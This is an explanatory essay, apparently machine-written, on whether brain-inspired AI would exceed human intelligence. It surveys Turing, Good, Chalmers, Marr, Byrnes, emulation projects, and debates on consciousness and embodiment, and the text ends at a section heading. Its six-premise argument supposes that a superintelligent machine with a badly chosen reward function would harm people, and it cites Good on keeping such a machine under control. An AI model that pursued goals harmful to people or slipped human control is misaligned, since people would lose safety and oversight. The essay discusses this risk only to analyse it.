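# Copying the Principles of the Human Brain into a Computer: Would the Machine Be Smarter than Humans, and What Would It Do?

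## The argument and what "copying the brain" means

In one proposed route to machine intelligence, scientists would find out how the human brain produces intelligent thought and action, and engineers would write that method as a program for a digital computer. Philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree about whether the machine would be more intelligent than people, what it would try to do, and whether people would be better off for having built it. They disagree in part because "copying the brain" can mean several projects that need different knowledge and would produce different machines.

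A human brain contains roughly 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. The signals cross at synapses, junctions where a pulse in one neuron makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Experience changes the strength of synapses, and neuroscientists think these changes are a large part of how animals learn. The cortex, the folded sheet that covers most of the human brain, handles much of perception, speech and planning.

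Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems and get things done, judged by what a system does, whether or not it has inner experience. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) can solve unfamiliar problems and get things done across domains, as human adults can alone or in groups. A superintelligence far outperforms the best humans in practically every intellectual domain.

### The six premises

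The worry that copying the brain would end badly depends on six claims:

1. The brain's intelligence is computation that a digital machine can run.
2. People can learn the principles of that computation well enough to program them.
3. Affordable hardware can run the program.
4. Once a program reaches human level, people or the program itself can take it further.
5. The program's goals come from its reward function, not from its intelligence.
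6. The goals it is likely to get would lead it to harm people.

The term "reward function" in premise 5 comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns which actions to take from a numerical signal of success, called the reward. The reward function is the rule that computes this signal. A chess program might receive 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the programmer swaps the 1 and the −1, the same learning method produces a program that is very good at losing. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues that the brain also has something like a reward function, in which pain counts as bad and eating when hungry counts as good. He expects that the source code of a machine built on the brain's principles would have an empty slot for a reward function, where programmers could put anything.

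Together, premises 1 to 3 imply a machine at about the human level, and premise 4 adds that it becomes a superintelligence. Someone can accept all four and still be optimistic about the result. They might reject premise 5 because they think a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to see what is right and want it, or reject only premise 6 because they trust engineers to write a good reward function. Rejecting premise 4 is less reassuring than it may seem, because people can run many copies of a human-level program.

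A long argument is also weaker than its individual premises suggest. A reader who gives each of the six premises a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all six together about 53 per cent (0.9 to the sixth power). At 80 per cent each, the figure falls to 26 per cent. These numbers are illustrative and cover only this route to dangerous machines. If premise 2 fails because the brain is too hard to understand, such machines might still come from methods that borrow little from it.

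### Where the argument comes from

The English mathematician Alan Turing gave an early version of premise 1 in a BBC lecture, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951). He began from what he called the universality of digital computers, which means that such a computer can replace any other calculating machine, that is, any machine that takes in data and later prints out results. The programmer only has to make the computer work out what the other machine would print, and then print that. So if real brains are "a sort of machine", a digital computer with a suitable program will behave like a brain.

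Turing acknowledged that this rested on three assumptions. The brain has to resemble a calculator more than a bulldozer, in that its output is what matters. Its behaviour has to be predictable by calculation in principle, which the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied because of quantum indeterminacy. And the computer needs enough speed and storage. Turing thought the machines of his day might be fast enough but needed at least a hundred times the storage of the Manchester computer. He compared the programmer to a man on a desert island who has to write a treatise on family life on Mars, but has no paper and would not know what to write if he had it. The missing paper corresponds to premise 3 and the missing knowledge to premise 2. He still expected someone to find the program, and he guessed that finding it would have much in common with teaching. He also said that a thinking machine might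 think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?"

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, made the classic argument for premise 4. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought that building the first one would require a better understanding of the human brain, or of human thought, or both, and that it would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to guess the principles of later machines, which other machines would design.

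Good also considered something close to premises 5 and 6. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He famously remarked that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later writers often leave out that condition. Despite the danger, Good opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

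The philosopher David Chalmers turned these ideas into explicit arguments. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "emulation" for a simulation of a brain's internal processes that is close enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. His emulation argument then runs:

- (i) The human brain is a machine.
- (ii) Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
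- (iii) If people emulate it, there will be AI.
- (iv) So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

Chalmers supports step (i) by arguing that every organ appears to be a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, and he sees no reason to think the brain is an exception. Step (ii) follows if a computer can simulate microphysical processes to any desired accuracy, because simulating all the brain's particles would also simulate the brain. He adds that science keeps getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines. Step (iii) is nearly true by definition, since an emulation behaves roughly as the person did and Chalmers measures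 intelligence entirely by behaviour.

Critics reject different steps of the argument. The philosopher J. R. Lucas denied (i), arguing from Gödel's theorem that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied (ii), at least for computational machines. John Searle and Ned Block denied (iii) because an emulation might behave exactly like a person and have no mind. Chalmers replies to Searle and Block that he measures intelligence by behaviour, and that a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. Penrose thinks the brain exploits quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but Chalmers replies that people could build artificial systems that exploit the same processes.

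That reply saves Chalmers's conclusion, which requires only some artificial system. It doesn't support premise 1, which is about digital computers and is false if Penrose is right about the brain. The case for step (ii) also has a gap between principle and practice. Nobody will simulate a brain particle by particle, so a workable emulation has to omit almost all the physical detail, and its builders have to know which details they can safely omit.

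The emulation argument also does not use premise 2. The builders need good scanners and big computers, but they need not know why the brain is intelligent. The drawback, Chalmers points out, is that brain emulation is not obviously an "extendible" method of producing AI, one that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Past a certain point, a better emulation of a brain is just a more exact copy of the same brain. Emulation alone would not take anyone above the human level, but he thinks emulations might still help people get further if researchers ran them on faster hardware, modified them, or studied them to learn how thinking works. The designers of a learning algorithm, by contrast, can adjust it and train it for longer. So premise 4 is easier to defend for a machine whose builders have learned the brain's principles than for one whose builders have only copied its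 wiring.

### Three levels and three kinds of copying

The British neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard tool for separating these projects in his book *Vision* (1982). He held that a full account of any information-processing system has three levels: what the system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the physical material that carries it out. His example was a cash register. It computes addition because the total should not depend on the order of the items. The algorithm might add decimal digits from right to left and carry the ones, or it might work in binary. The material might be toothed wheels or transistors. Each level constrains the others only loosely, so two registers can reach the same total by different procedures, and one procedure can run on different machinery. Marr thought that people who studied only neurons would never understand perception, just as nobody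 could understand bird flight by studying only feathers.

For a brain that learns, the top level might be "predict the next sensory input". The middle level would include the rule for how prediction errors change the strength of connections. The bottom level consists of the membranes, the chemical transmitters and everything else a neuron is made of.

Brain emulation works from the bottom up, reproducing one particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain does. The copy includes the brain's algorithm even if nobody can identify it. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025), a physician who led a survey of the field, contrasts emulation, which recreates the internal architecture that generates behaviour, with simulation, which only matches the behaviour. His requirements for a "biologically faithful" emulation include a verified wiring diagram of all the neurons, several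 kinds of cell, connections that grow and disappear, chemical signals that act across many cells at once, timing to the millisecond, and a virtual body. No existing model of any animal meets all of these requirements. Schons also says that nobody knows how much of this accuracy a copy would need to preserve a person's identity.

Copying principles means working at the middle level. Byrnes calls the result brain-like AGI, meaning an AGI that uses the same main principles of learning and thinking as the human brain, without copying any individual brain. It would start without anyone's memories and have to learn about the world for itself. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, a 2022 post, Byrnes calls copying the principles dramatically easier than understanding the brain in full, and compares it to knowing how to train an image-recognition network. An engineer can train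 such a network without being able to explain what each connection in it is for.

Loose inspiration requires even less similarity to the brain, because an engineer can borrow an idea from neuroscience and then change it in whatever way makes the program work better. Artificial neural networks began this way. Quanta Magazine (2025) recounts that in 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed that each neuron is a logic device that is either on or off, and that a network of these devices can perform simple calculations. They were trying to describe the nervous system, but later computing researchers kept the network and freely changed the rest.

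| | What people copy | What they must understand | What the machine knows at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | One brain's structure and activity | How to scan it, and which details matter | What that person knew |
| Brain-like AGI | The main principles of learning and thinking | Those principles, but not the details of any adult brain | Very little |
| Loose inspiration | An idea or two | Whatever makes the program work | Depends on the design |

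Neuromorphic chips, such as Intel's Loihi, have circuits that imitate neurons and synapses by passing spikes to one another and keeping memory close to where the computing happens, mostly to save energy. They copy the brain at Marr's bottom level, the material. They do not belong in any one row because engineers could use them for an emulation, a brain-like AGI, or a program unrelated to brains. By Turing's universality argument, an ordinary chip could calculate the same results, perhaps more slowly or with a higher electricity bill. Neuromorphic hardware therefore matters only to premise 3, which is about cost.

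### Trying the distinction on cases

Suppose a laboratory scans a physicist's brain and the emulation works. It talks as she does and solves the problems she can solve, but nobody in the laboratory can explain how. Premises 1 and 3 hold in this case, although premise 2 is false. Premise 5 also changes, because no programmer wrote a reward function. The emulation has the physicist's drives and attachments because the laboratory copied them with everything else. Her character is therefore the place to start in judging how dangerous the emulation is, but it would not help in judging a brain-like AGI.

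The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, holds around four fifths of the brain's neurons. A very few people grow up without one. They tend to walk unsteadily and slur their speech, and many were late to walk or talk, but some live independently and hold jobs. An emulation of an ordinary person that left out the cerebellum would fail, because it would not behave as that person does. But someone who wants to copy only the principles of general intelligence may be able to leave out most of the brain's neurons. These cases are suggestive evidence for that at best, because a brain that develops without a cerebellum has years to shift the work elsewhere, and doctors often find that such patients have difficulties with thinking and emotion as well as movement. The cases show that general intelligence can exist without a cerebellum, but not that the cerebellum contributes nothing to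 it.

The Wright brothers are a popular example of copying a principle. In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that buzzards seemed to recover their balance in a gust by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers built a machine whose wings the pilot could twist. They took lift and balance from soaring birds, left out flapping, feathers and muscle, and used an engine and propellers for thrust. But decades later, Orville Wright could not recall anything they had first learned from birds. He remembered working out a principle with his brother and then watching birds to see whether they used it too. Brain-like AGI could be developed either way. Byrnes's definition concerns the principles the machine uses, so it applies whether engineers learn them from the brain or discover them independently.

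AlphaZero may share some of the brain's principles, but it is not an AGI of any kind, because it cannot take on problems outside its board games. DeepMind, an AI company that Google owns, built the program in 2017 to learn chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. A neural network takes in the board position and produces a list of promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses both to explore possible continuations and choose a move. After each game, training adjusts the network towards the moves favoured by the search and the actual result. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to have much in common with "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning", in which one component picks actions, another judges how well things are going, and a model predicts what each action would lead to. AlphaZero has a version of each, but its model consists of the rules of the game,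 which the programmers supplied, whereas a person has to form a model of the world from experience.

### Do today's networks already work like the cortex?

The last case is the large language model (LLM), a neural network that engineers first train to predict human text and then adjust with further training. An LLM is not a brain emulation, because it isn't made by scanning a brain. Schons classes LLMs as simulations because they reproduce what people write without the mechanisms people use to write it. Researchers disagree about whether LLMs have still arrived at the cortex's main principles in a different way.

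Beren Millidge, who has worked in both computational neuroscience and machine learning, has written that machine-learning models capture many of the cortex's principles. Some recent neuroscience is consistent with this view. LLMs learn mostly by self-supervised learning, in which a network predicts one part of its data from another without human labels. The University of Oxford has reported a model of the cortex, from work led by the doctoral student Kevin Nejad, in which the cortical layers are well suited to this kind of learning. The model is a hypothesis with testable predictions, and experiments have not yet settled whether the real cortex learns this way.

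A second body of evidence comes from giving a person and a network the same sentences and measuring how well the network's internal activity predicts the person's brain activity. Badr AlKhamissi, a doctoral student at the Swiss university EPFL, told Foom magazine that the similarity is probably increasing as models improve, but added, "We're not 100% sure about it" (reposted by Slashdot as *How Much Do AI Models Resemble a Brain?*, 2026).

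Marr's levels help show how far such comparisons can go. Two systems that handle the same sentences have to track many of the same things, such as who did what to whom, so their activity might be similar even if they learned by entirely different rules. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, published by the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, warns that a high "brain score" is rarely enough to explain why a language model resembles the brain. It recommends finding the relevant mechanism inside the model and disturbing it to see whether the resemblance disappears. Another Transmitter article describes the artificial neurons and synapses as radically simplified versions of real ones, and the training as very different from how children usually learn. It reports that many scientists conclude from the humanlike output that such details do not matter. That inference is fair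 for the physical material but leaves open whether the algorithms match, since a different algorithm could also produce humanlike output, particularly when it is trained on human output.

Byrnes thinks the algorithms do not match. He sees the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings and that nobody has found yet. He argues that researchers with a correct and complete theory of the cortex could write a program that does everything the cortex can do, including inventing new branches of science and running large companies. He also attributes most of the power of LLMs to imitating human text, whereas humanity produced language and science with no such text to imitate. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which announces his revised series, restates his view that today's LLMs are not AGI because, although they do well on benchmarks and "book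 smarts", they have large gaps when they must plan and carry out long projects on their own. This reason is the most vulnerable to new evidence, because each new generation of models can be checked for those gaps.

Byrnes's opponents reply that the cortex might be running a familiar algorithm in a form that nobody has yet recognized. Artificial networks are usually trained by backpropagation, which traces each error back through every layer to work out how to change each connection. Neurons do not seem able to do this in the form that engineers use, so a brain's version could look quite different. The opponents also point out that several different network designs perform about as well as the transformer, the design behind most LLMs, and they take this as a sign that scale matters more than any undiscovered technique. Byrnes's side can respond that all those designs share the same limit.

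A position in between seems at least as plausible as either. On this view, LLMs have copied a general principle of the cortex, building a large predictive model, but not the principles of the whole brain, because they lack a counterpart to the rest of it, including the older structures that supply drives and rewards.

The evidence so far does not show which view is right. If Millidge is right, people have already done much of what premise 2 requires, and experience with LLMs is direct evidence about how a brain-like machine would behave. If Byrnes is right, most of that work lies ahead, and a chatbot's good behavior is poor evidence about how a machine would behave if it learned from its own reward function and had no human text to imitate.

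## Whether a digital machine can do what the brain does

Both sides in the dispute over LLMs accept premise 1. They agree that a digital computer could run the cortex's algorithm but disagree about what that algorithm is. Other critics reject the premise, but many of their objections concern consciousness, and a machine could act intelligently even if those objections were right.

### The physical argument

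The brain is a physical object whose state changes over time. Linssen and Koene (2025) say in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that scientists can measure this state and describe its changes mathematically, so that a computer can simulate them. They see no fundamental obstacle to a simulation with enough biophysical detail behaving indistinguishably from the original person. Both work at the Carboncopies Foundation, which is devoted to minds that run on materials other than brain tissue, and they take it as an axiom that brain emulation is feasible. Their paper therefore only weakly supports premise 1, but it explains well what a simulation would have to get right.

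A neuron's voltage changes continuously, whereas a digital simulation moves in jumps. If V is the voltage and f(V) is its rate of change, the simplest method is

V(t + Δt) ≈ V(t) + Δt × f(V(t))

where Δt is the length of each jump. Shorter jumps usually bring the result closer to the true solution, up to a point, but halving them typically doubles the amount of calculation. The computer also has to round its numbers. The usual 64-bit format keeps about 16 decimal digits, and some brain models make do with 8 bits or fewer.

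Digital computers can approximate many processes that they generally cannot reproduce exactly, however short the time steps. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, gives the examples of continuous quantities, random events and chaotic processes, in which tiny initial differences grow into large ones. A simulated brain's activity would therefore drift away from that of the original brain.

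But a living brain would also diverge from its first run if it could live through the same morning twice, because ion channels, the pores that let current through a neuron's membrane, open and close partly at random. People recognize their friends and finish their sentences despite this noise, so their intelligence can hardly depend on differences far smaller than the noise. A simulation only has to behave as the person might well have behaved. Turing made a similar point in 1950 about an analogue machine that calculates π. A digital computer could not predict the machine's exact answer, but it could choose between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would struggle to tell the two machines apart.

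By the noise argument, a program needs to track each quantity only to a limited precision, but this leaves open which quantities it must track. Linssen and Koene list many candidates, including genes that switch on and off with a neuron's activity, dozens of chemical transmitters, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. They also warn that effects too subtle to notice individually might add up to a large one.

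The physical argument would fail if something outside physics helped to control the brain. Chalmers calls this possibility perhaps the most important objection left after he has answered the others. He sees little evidence for it, but does not consider the matter entirely settled.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Substrate independence is the claim that a property depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what the parts are made of. Addition is substrate-independent, as Marr's cash registers show, but digestion is not, because a simulated stomach doesn't digest real food. The question for premise 1 is whether intelligence is more like addition or digestion.

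Philosophers often approach this question by imagining that surgeons replace a brain's neurons one at a time. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) describes a version in which a silicon chip first replaces a single neuron. Sensors on the chip convert the electrical and chemical signals that the neuron would have received into digital ones. The chip calculates how the neuron would have responded, and other devices convert the result back into electrical and chemical outputs. The surgeons then replace a neighbouring neuron, connect the two chips directly, and continue until no neurons remain.

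The person's behaviour stays the same throughout because every chip sends the signals that the neuron it replaced would have sent. The muscles get the same commands, so the person gives the same answers and solves the same problems. But this assumes that a chip can do everything a neuron does, including growing new connections and responding to chemicals that drift in from distant cells.

Chalmers does not need to defend that assumption. His principle is that systems with the same functional organization, meaning the same pattern of cause and effect among their parts, have the same experiences. If no chip could match a neuron, no silicon system would share a brain's organization, and the principle would not apply to silicon. Premise 1, however, would be seriously weakened if neurons did something important that chips could not match. The thought experiment helps premise 1 modestly, by reducing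 a question about the whole brain to one about a single cell and its surroundings.

The neuron-replacement argument is less decisive about experience. Suppose that the all-silicon person, whom Chalmers calls Robot, feels nothing. Then experience either vanished when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron or faded gradually. Chalmers thinks a sudden disappearance would require a break in the laws of nature unlike any known one. To illustrate fading, he imagines Joe, who is halfway through the replacement and watching a basketball game. Joe says that the players' uniforms are bright red, but he experiences only a tepid pink. He is rational and attentive, yet he is wrong about almost everything he feels. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes that experience would not fade and Robot is conscious.

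John Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realizes that she is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears her own voice calmly say that she sees a red object. Chalmers replies that this new thought has nowhere to occur, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and Searle would hardly attribute the thought to the chips.

Chalmers presents this as a plausibility argument, not a proof, and some philosophers have resisted it. Andreas Mogensen, in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, appeals partly to vagueness. Just as no exact number of grains separates a heap of sand from a non-heap, there may be no exact point at which a system stops being conscious. Eric Schwitzgebel, whose essay Downes.ca summarizes, raises what he calls the audience problem. The half-silicon person will insist that nothing has changed, but people who doubted that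 silicon could be conscious have no reason to believe this, because the set-up guarantees that the person would say the same thing either way.

### Acting intelligently and being conscious

In Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment (1980), a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to assemble replies that a native speaker could have written. Searle argues that the man understands none of the Chinese, and that a computer running the same program wouldn't either, because it only manipulates symbols according to their shapes. The usual reply is that the man is just one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he does not.

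Searle's Chinese Room assumes that the room gives excellent answers, whether or not it understands Chinese. The thought experiment is therefore no evidence that computers will fail at intelligent tasks such as designing a bridge.

Seth draws the same distinction explicitly, and counts a system as conscious if it feels like something to be that system. He defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems, and perhaps not all of them, are conscious. He argues that the kind of computation today's AI uses is probably not enough for consciousness. Computational functionalism is the opposing view that the right computation is enough, whatever the material. Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Their disagreement matters mainly for the moral standing of machines.

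Seth does suggest that consciousness might be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence. If so, a machine that could never be conscious might also fail at some tasks. But if experience changes what people say and do, it presumably does so by changing how their neurons fire. A program that reproduced the firing would then reproduce the behaviour, whether or not it had the experience.

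### Gödel's theorem

Penrose's objection is about what a machine can do. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that for any consistent formal system that can handle basic arithmetic, there is a true statement of arithmetic that the system cannot prove. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a machine can apply.

Penrose developed Lucas's argument from this theorem in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose that a program can prove everything a mathematician can establish with certainty. If she knows that the program is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, she can use Gödel's method to write a statement that she can see is true but that the program cannot prove. She has then established something that the program cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

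The argument's weak step is the assumption that she knows the program is sound. A program that matched all her mathematical ability might be far too complicated for her to check. She would then know only that the statement is true if the program is consistent, and the program can prove that conditional claim too. Real mathematicians also make mistakes, and the theorem's limit does not apply to a reasoner that sometimes contradicts itself. Turing anticipated this point in a 1947 lecture, saying that if people expect a machine to be infallible, "it cannot also be intelligent".

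Penrose also needs a physical process that could give brains this extra power. Ordinary quantum computing would not be enough, because a conventional computer can simulate a quantum one, although often very slowly. Penrose therefore appeals to undiscovered physics, and he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have proposed that it acts in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the required quantum states would collapse within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, far too quickly to affect a neuron's firing. Hameroff and his colleagues disputed his assumptions. Even so, Penrose's objection depends on a doubtful argument from logic and on unknown physics, so it gives only a weak reason to reject premise 1.

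### Bodies

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill does not consist of following rules. An expert driver sees what matters in a situation without consulting a list of facts about traffic, because she has a body, has needs and has spent years dealing with the world. Dreyfus was writing about programs that stored knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, and their later difficulties with everyday common sense largely supported his argument.

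Dreyfus's argument has less force against neural networks. Chalmers points out that Dreyfus could accept that the brain is a different sort of mechanism, such as a network of simple units with no explicit rules for a task like driving. A digital computer can run such a network by following rules for updating each unit, and none of those rules is about driving.

This reply doesn't refute the point about bodies. USC Chan, the University of Southern California's division of occupational science and occupational therapy, reports a recent version of that point from a researcher named Kadambi. When a dinner guest asks where the salt is, the host interprets the guest's motives, locates her own body and plans a reach. Kadambi and her co-authors argue that today's AI lacks this "internal embodiment", and that this limits its reasoning about space, actions and social situations. If they are right,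 the builders of a brain-like machine have to add internal embodiment, but the argument doesn't show that they can't do so digitally.

In his revised *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes argues that if an AGI needs a body, programmers can give it a virtual one, and if it needs hormones, they can give it virtual hormones. He also points out that people with lifelong quadriplegia still become intelligent adults.

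These replies refute the claim that intelligence requires ordinary movement. But a person with quadriplegia still has a heartbeat, hunger, hormones, usually sight and hearing, and other people to talk to, so the example does not show what a mind would be like without a body. Virtual hormones would help only if programmers knew how real hormones affect learning and thought. A program with a virtual body can learn only from the world its programmers build, unless they connect it to a robot. If it knocks over a virtual glass of milk, what it learns is limited by what they knew about liquids, while a child who spills real milk has no such limit.

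An emulation would be even more demanding, because it would already expect a particular body. The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Why embodiment does not make mind copying impossible* (2017) supports this with the example of apotemnophilia, the desire to lose a healthy limb, which may arise when the brain's map of the body leaves that limb out. The post concludes that a copied mind would need a virtual or robotic body. A brain-like AGI might have an easier time, since it could learn to use whatever body it had from the start.

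### Idealized models and living matter

In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists cope with the brain's overwhelming complexity by simplifying it, and that describing it as a computer is one of these simplifications. Researchers leave out much of the brain's biology and often study it in tightly controlled laboratory tasks, which make its activity look more orderly than it is elsewhere. A computational model that works well in these conditions is useful, but its success does not show that the brain is a computer. Her later paper *Evidencing Biological Naturalism* (2026) takes up the separate question of machine consciousness and describes computational functionalism as the dominant position in that debate.

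Supporters of brain emulation can accept much of this. Linssen and Koene themselves call a model an idealization, which may or may not make useful predictions outside the conditions it was built for. This matters because a general intelligence has to cope with unfamiliar conditions. A model that fits recordings of a monkey reaching for a target could fail badly as a general account of how monkeys control their arms. Still, an idealized program that did solve unfamiliar problems would be intelligent, even if it described the brain poorly. Chirimuuta's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that scientists have found the brain's principles than to doubt that a computer could run them.

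A more radical view is that the brain has no program to extract. Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru defended this position, which they call biological computationalism, in a December 2025 paper described in SciTechDaily's *The Brain’s Strange Way of Computing Could Explain Consciousness*. They accept that brains compute but deny that the computation can be separated from living tissue. Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* gives two main reasons: processes at different scales, from molecules to whole networks, depend on one another too closely to pull apart, and the brain's fluids carry out continuous computations alongside discrete ones. Research in Estonia's *Biological computation* (2026) says that, on this view, people who want synthetic consciousness should look for "the right kind of computing matter" instead of the right program.

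However, their conclusion is about consciousness. Milinkovic told The Brighter Side of News that scaling up current AI "improves performance" but would not make it conscious (*Scientists rethink consciousness in the age of intelligent machines*). SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) asks why material should matter for consciousness when it does not seem to matter for other things bodies do, such as controlling movement.

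Even if the argument is extended to intelligence, a close connection between scales does not make any of them impossible to compute, though a program may have to include more of them and so need more computing power. If every scale affects every other, a simulation that left out the molecules might go wrong at the level of thoughts. Seth says in an interview, Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, that a complete simulation of a brain would have to include metabolism, because some neurons interact with it. But some connections matter less than others. Linssen and Koene think some metabolic processes may affect behaviour in ways that are very hard to detect without special tests.

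The claim that brain-like intelligence needs special hardware has a similar answer. Milinkovic mentions experimental devices that compute with moving ions and fluids. These might do a brain's work faster or with less energy, but, as with neuromorphic chips, an ordinary computer could reproduce their results if engineers could describe precisely enough what the devices do. A robot that has to catch a ball needs fast computation, but a slow program could still prove a theorem, design a drug, or operate in a virtual world that ran equally slowly.

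### How much has to be computable

Premise 1 does not require the brain to be a digital computer. A hurricane is not a computer either, but forecasters can calculate roughly where it will go. Critics often reply that a simulated hurricane does not make anyone wet. *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the standard answer that a simulated calculator really does add. Intelligence is like the calculator, because a correct proof or a working design is just as useful when it comes from a simulation.

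Premise 1 requires only that a program can approximate the brain processes that affect what people can work out and achieve. It does not depend on the "bold" thesis, which Seth rejects as unconvincing, that a digital computer with enough storage could compute anything that any physical system does. To refute the premise, a critic would have to show that no program could approximate at least one of these brain processes well enough. Seth suggests that electromagnetic fields, the fine timing of signals and freely diffusing transmitters may be non-computational processes in the brain, but nobody has shown that human intelligence depends on any of them in a way that a program could not approximate.

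## Whether people can find out how the brain does it

Even if a program could do what the brain does, someone would have to learn enough about the brain to write it. Premise 2 is that people can learn this much. Many neuroscientists think they mainly lack data, and that large enough recordings and maps of the brain will lead them to its principles. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this belief on a device that people already understand completely.

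### The microprocessor test

Jonas and Kording used the standard methods of neuroscience to study a simulated MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers had already stripped the casing from a nearly identical chip, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. They had then written a simulator that tracks the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were three behaviours of an animal.

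One of those methods is to damage part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game. These transistors perform simple operations, such as steps in adding two numbers, and have no special connection with any game. Someone who saw only the test results might wrongly conclude that the chip has transistors specifically for running Donkey Kong.

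Another method is to look for cells that respond most strongly to a particular stimulus. In the chip, a few transistors switched on most often when the last pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording present is directly related to brightness. The average activity of whole regions of the chip had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation. The most successful method compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns. Two of these followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. Both signals are important, but someone who knew only about them could not explain how the chip runs a program.

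Electrical engineering students learn a much better explanation. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, performs the operation on numbers held in small stores called registers, and moves on to the next. None of the methods led to this explanation, even though the data were perfect.

Jonas and Kording warn against generalizing too freely from chips to brains. They used classic methods and recorded only the start of each game, and they suggest that making the chip repeat a single operation might have produced more meaningful results. In other respects, the chip should have been easier to understand than the brain, because it has one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time, whereas the brain has hundreds of types of neuron and a good deal of randomness.

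The study is good evidence that researchers will not find the brain's principles just by applying today's methods to more data. It is weaker evidence that they cannot find them by guessing. Jonas and Kording accept that someone may guess the right model and confirm it by experiment if the brain is simple, but that this approach may never succeed if it is not. Premise 2 therefore depends heavily on how simple the brain's principles are.

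### The worm and the rival theories

Pessimists also point to *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. In 1986, after 15 years of work, biologists published a map of its nervous system, with about 5,000 chemical synapses, but nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of the worm.

According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the volunteers of OpenWorm, a project that began in 2011, have made a simulated worm that crawls but cannot learn or follow a chemical trail to food. Its simulated neurons drive the body but receive no signals back from it. In 2024 another group produced BAAIWorm, which combines simple sensing with a realistic zigzag crawl.

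The wiring map lacks much of what a modeller needs. It shows where neurons touch but not how each neuron responds to its inputs, and researchers have made the necessary electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels. Neurons also influence one another without synapses, by releasing chemicals that drift to other cells. One team stimulated the worm's neurons with light, measured the effects across 23,433 pairs, and found that signals often took routes the map did not predict. Even the best recordings capture only about half of the worm's neurons at once.

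The worm shows that a wiring map is not enough for an emulation, but it is a poor test of whether people can find the principles of human intelligence. Zador (2019) explains in *A critique of pure learning* that the worm's genome is large enough to specify all its connections, and that the wiring is largely the same from worm to worm. Its nervous system may therefore be closer to a list of special cases than to the product of a general rule, so there might be no short principle to find in a worm, even if there is one in a mammal.

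For mammals, the pessimists complain instead that there are many theories of the cortex and none is generally accepted. In predictive coding, higher areas of the cortex send predictions to lower areas, which send back only the errors in those predictions. In Jeff Hawkins's Thousand Brains theory, the cortex consists of many thousands of small columns, each of which learns its own models of objects, and the columns vote on what the person is perceiving. The Oxford model described earlier gives the cortical layers a role in self-supervised learning. These theories may be partly compatible, since a column could learn its models by correcting prediction errors. But neuroscientists do not yet have the data to choose among them.

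### Why building may take less knowledge than explaining

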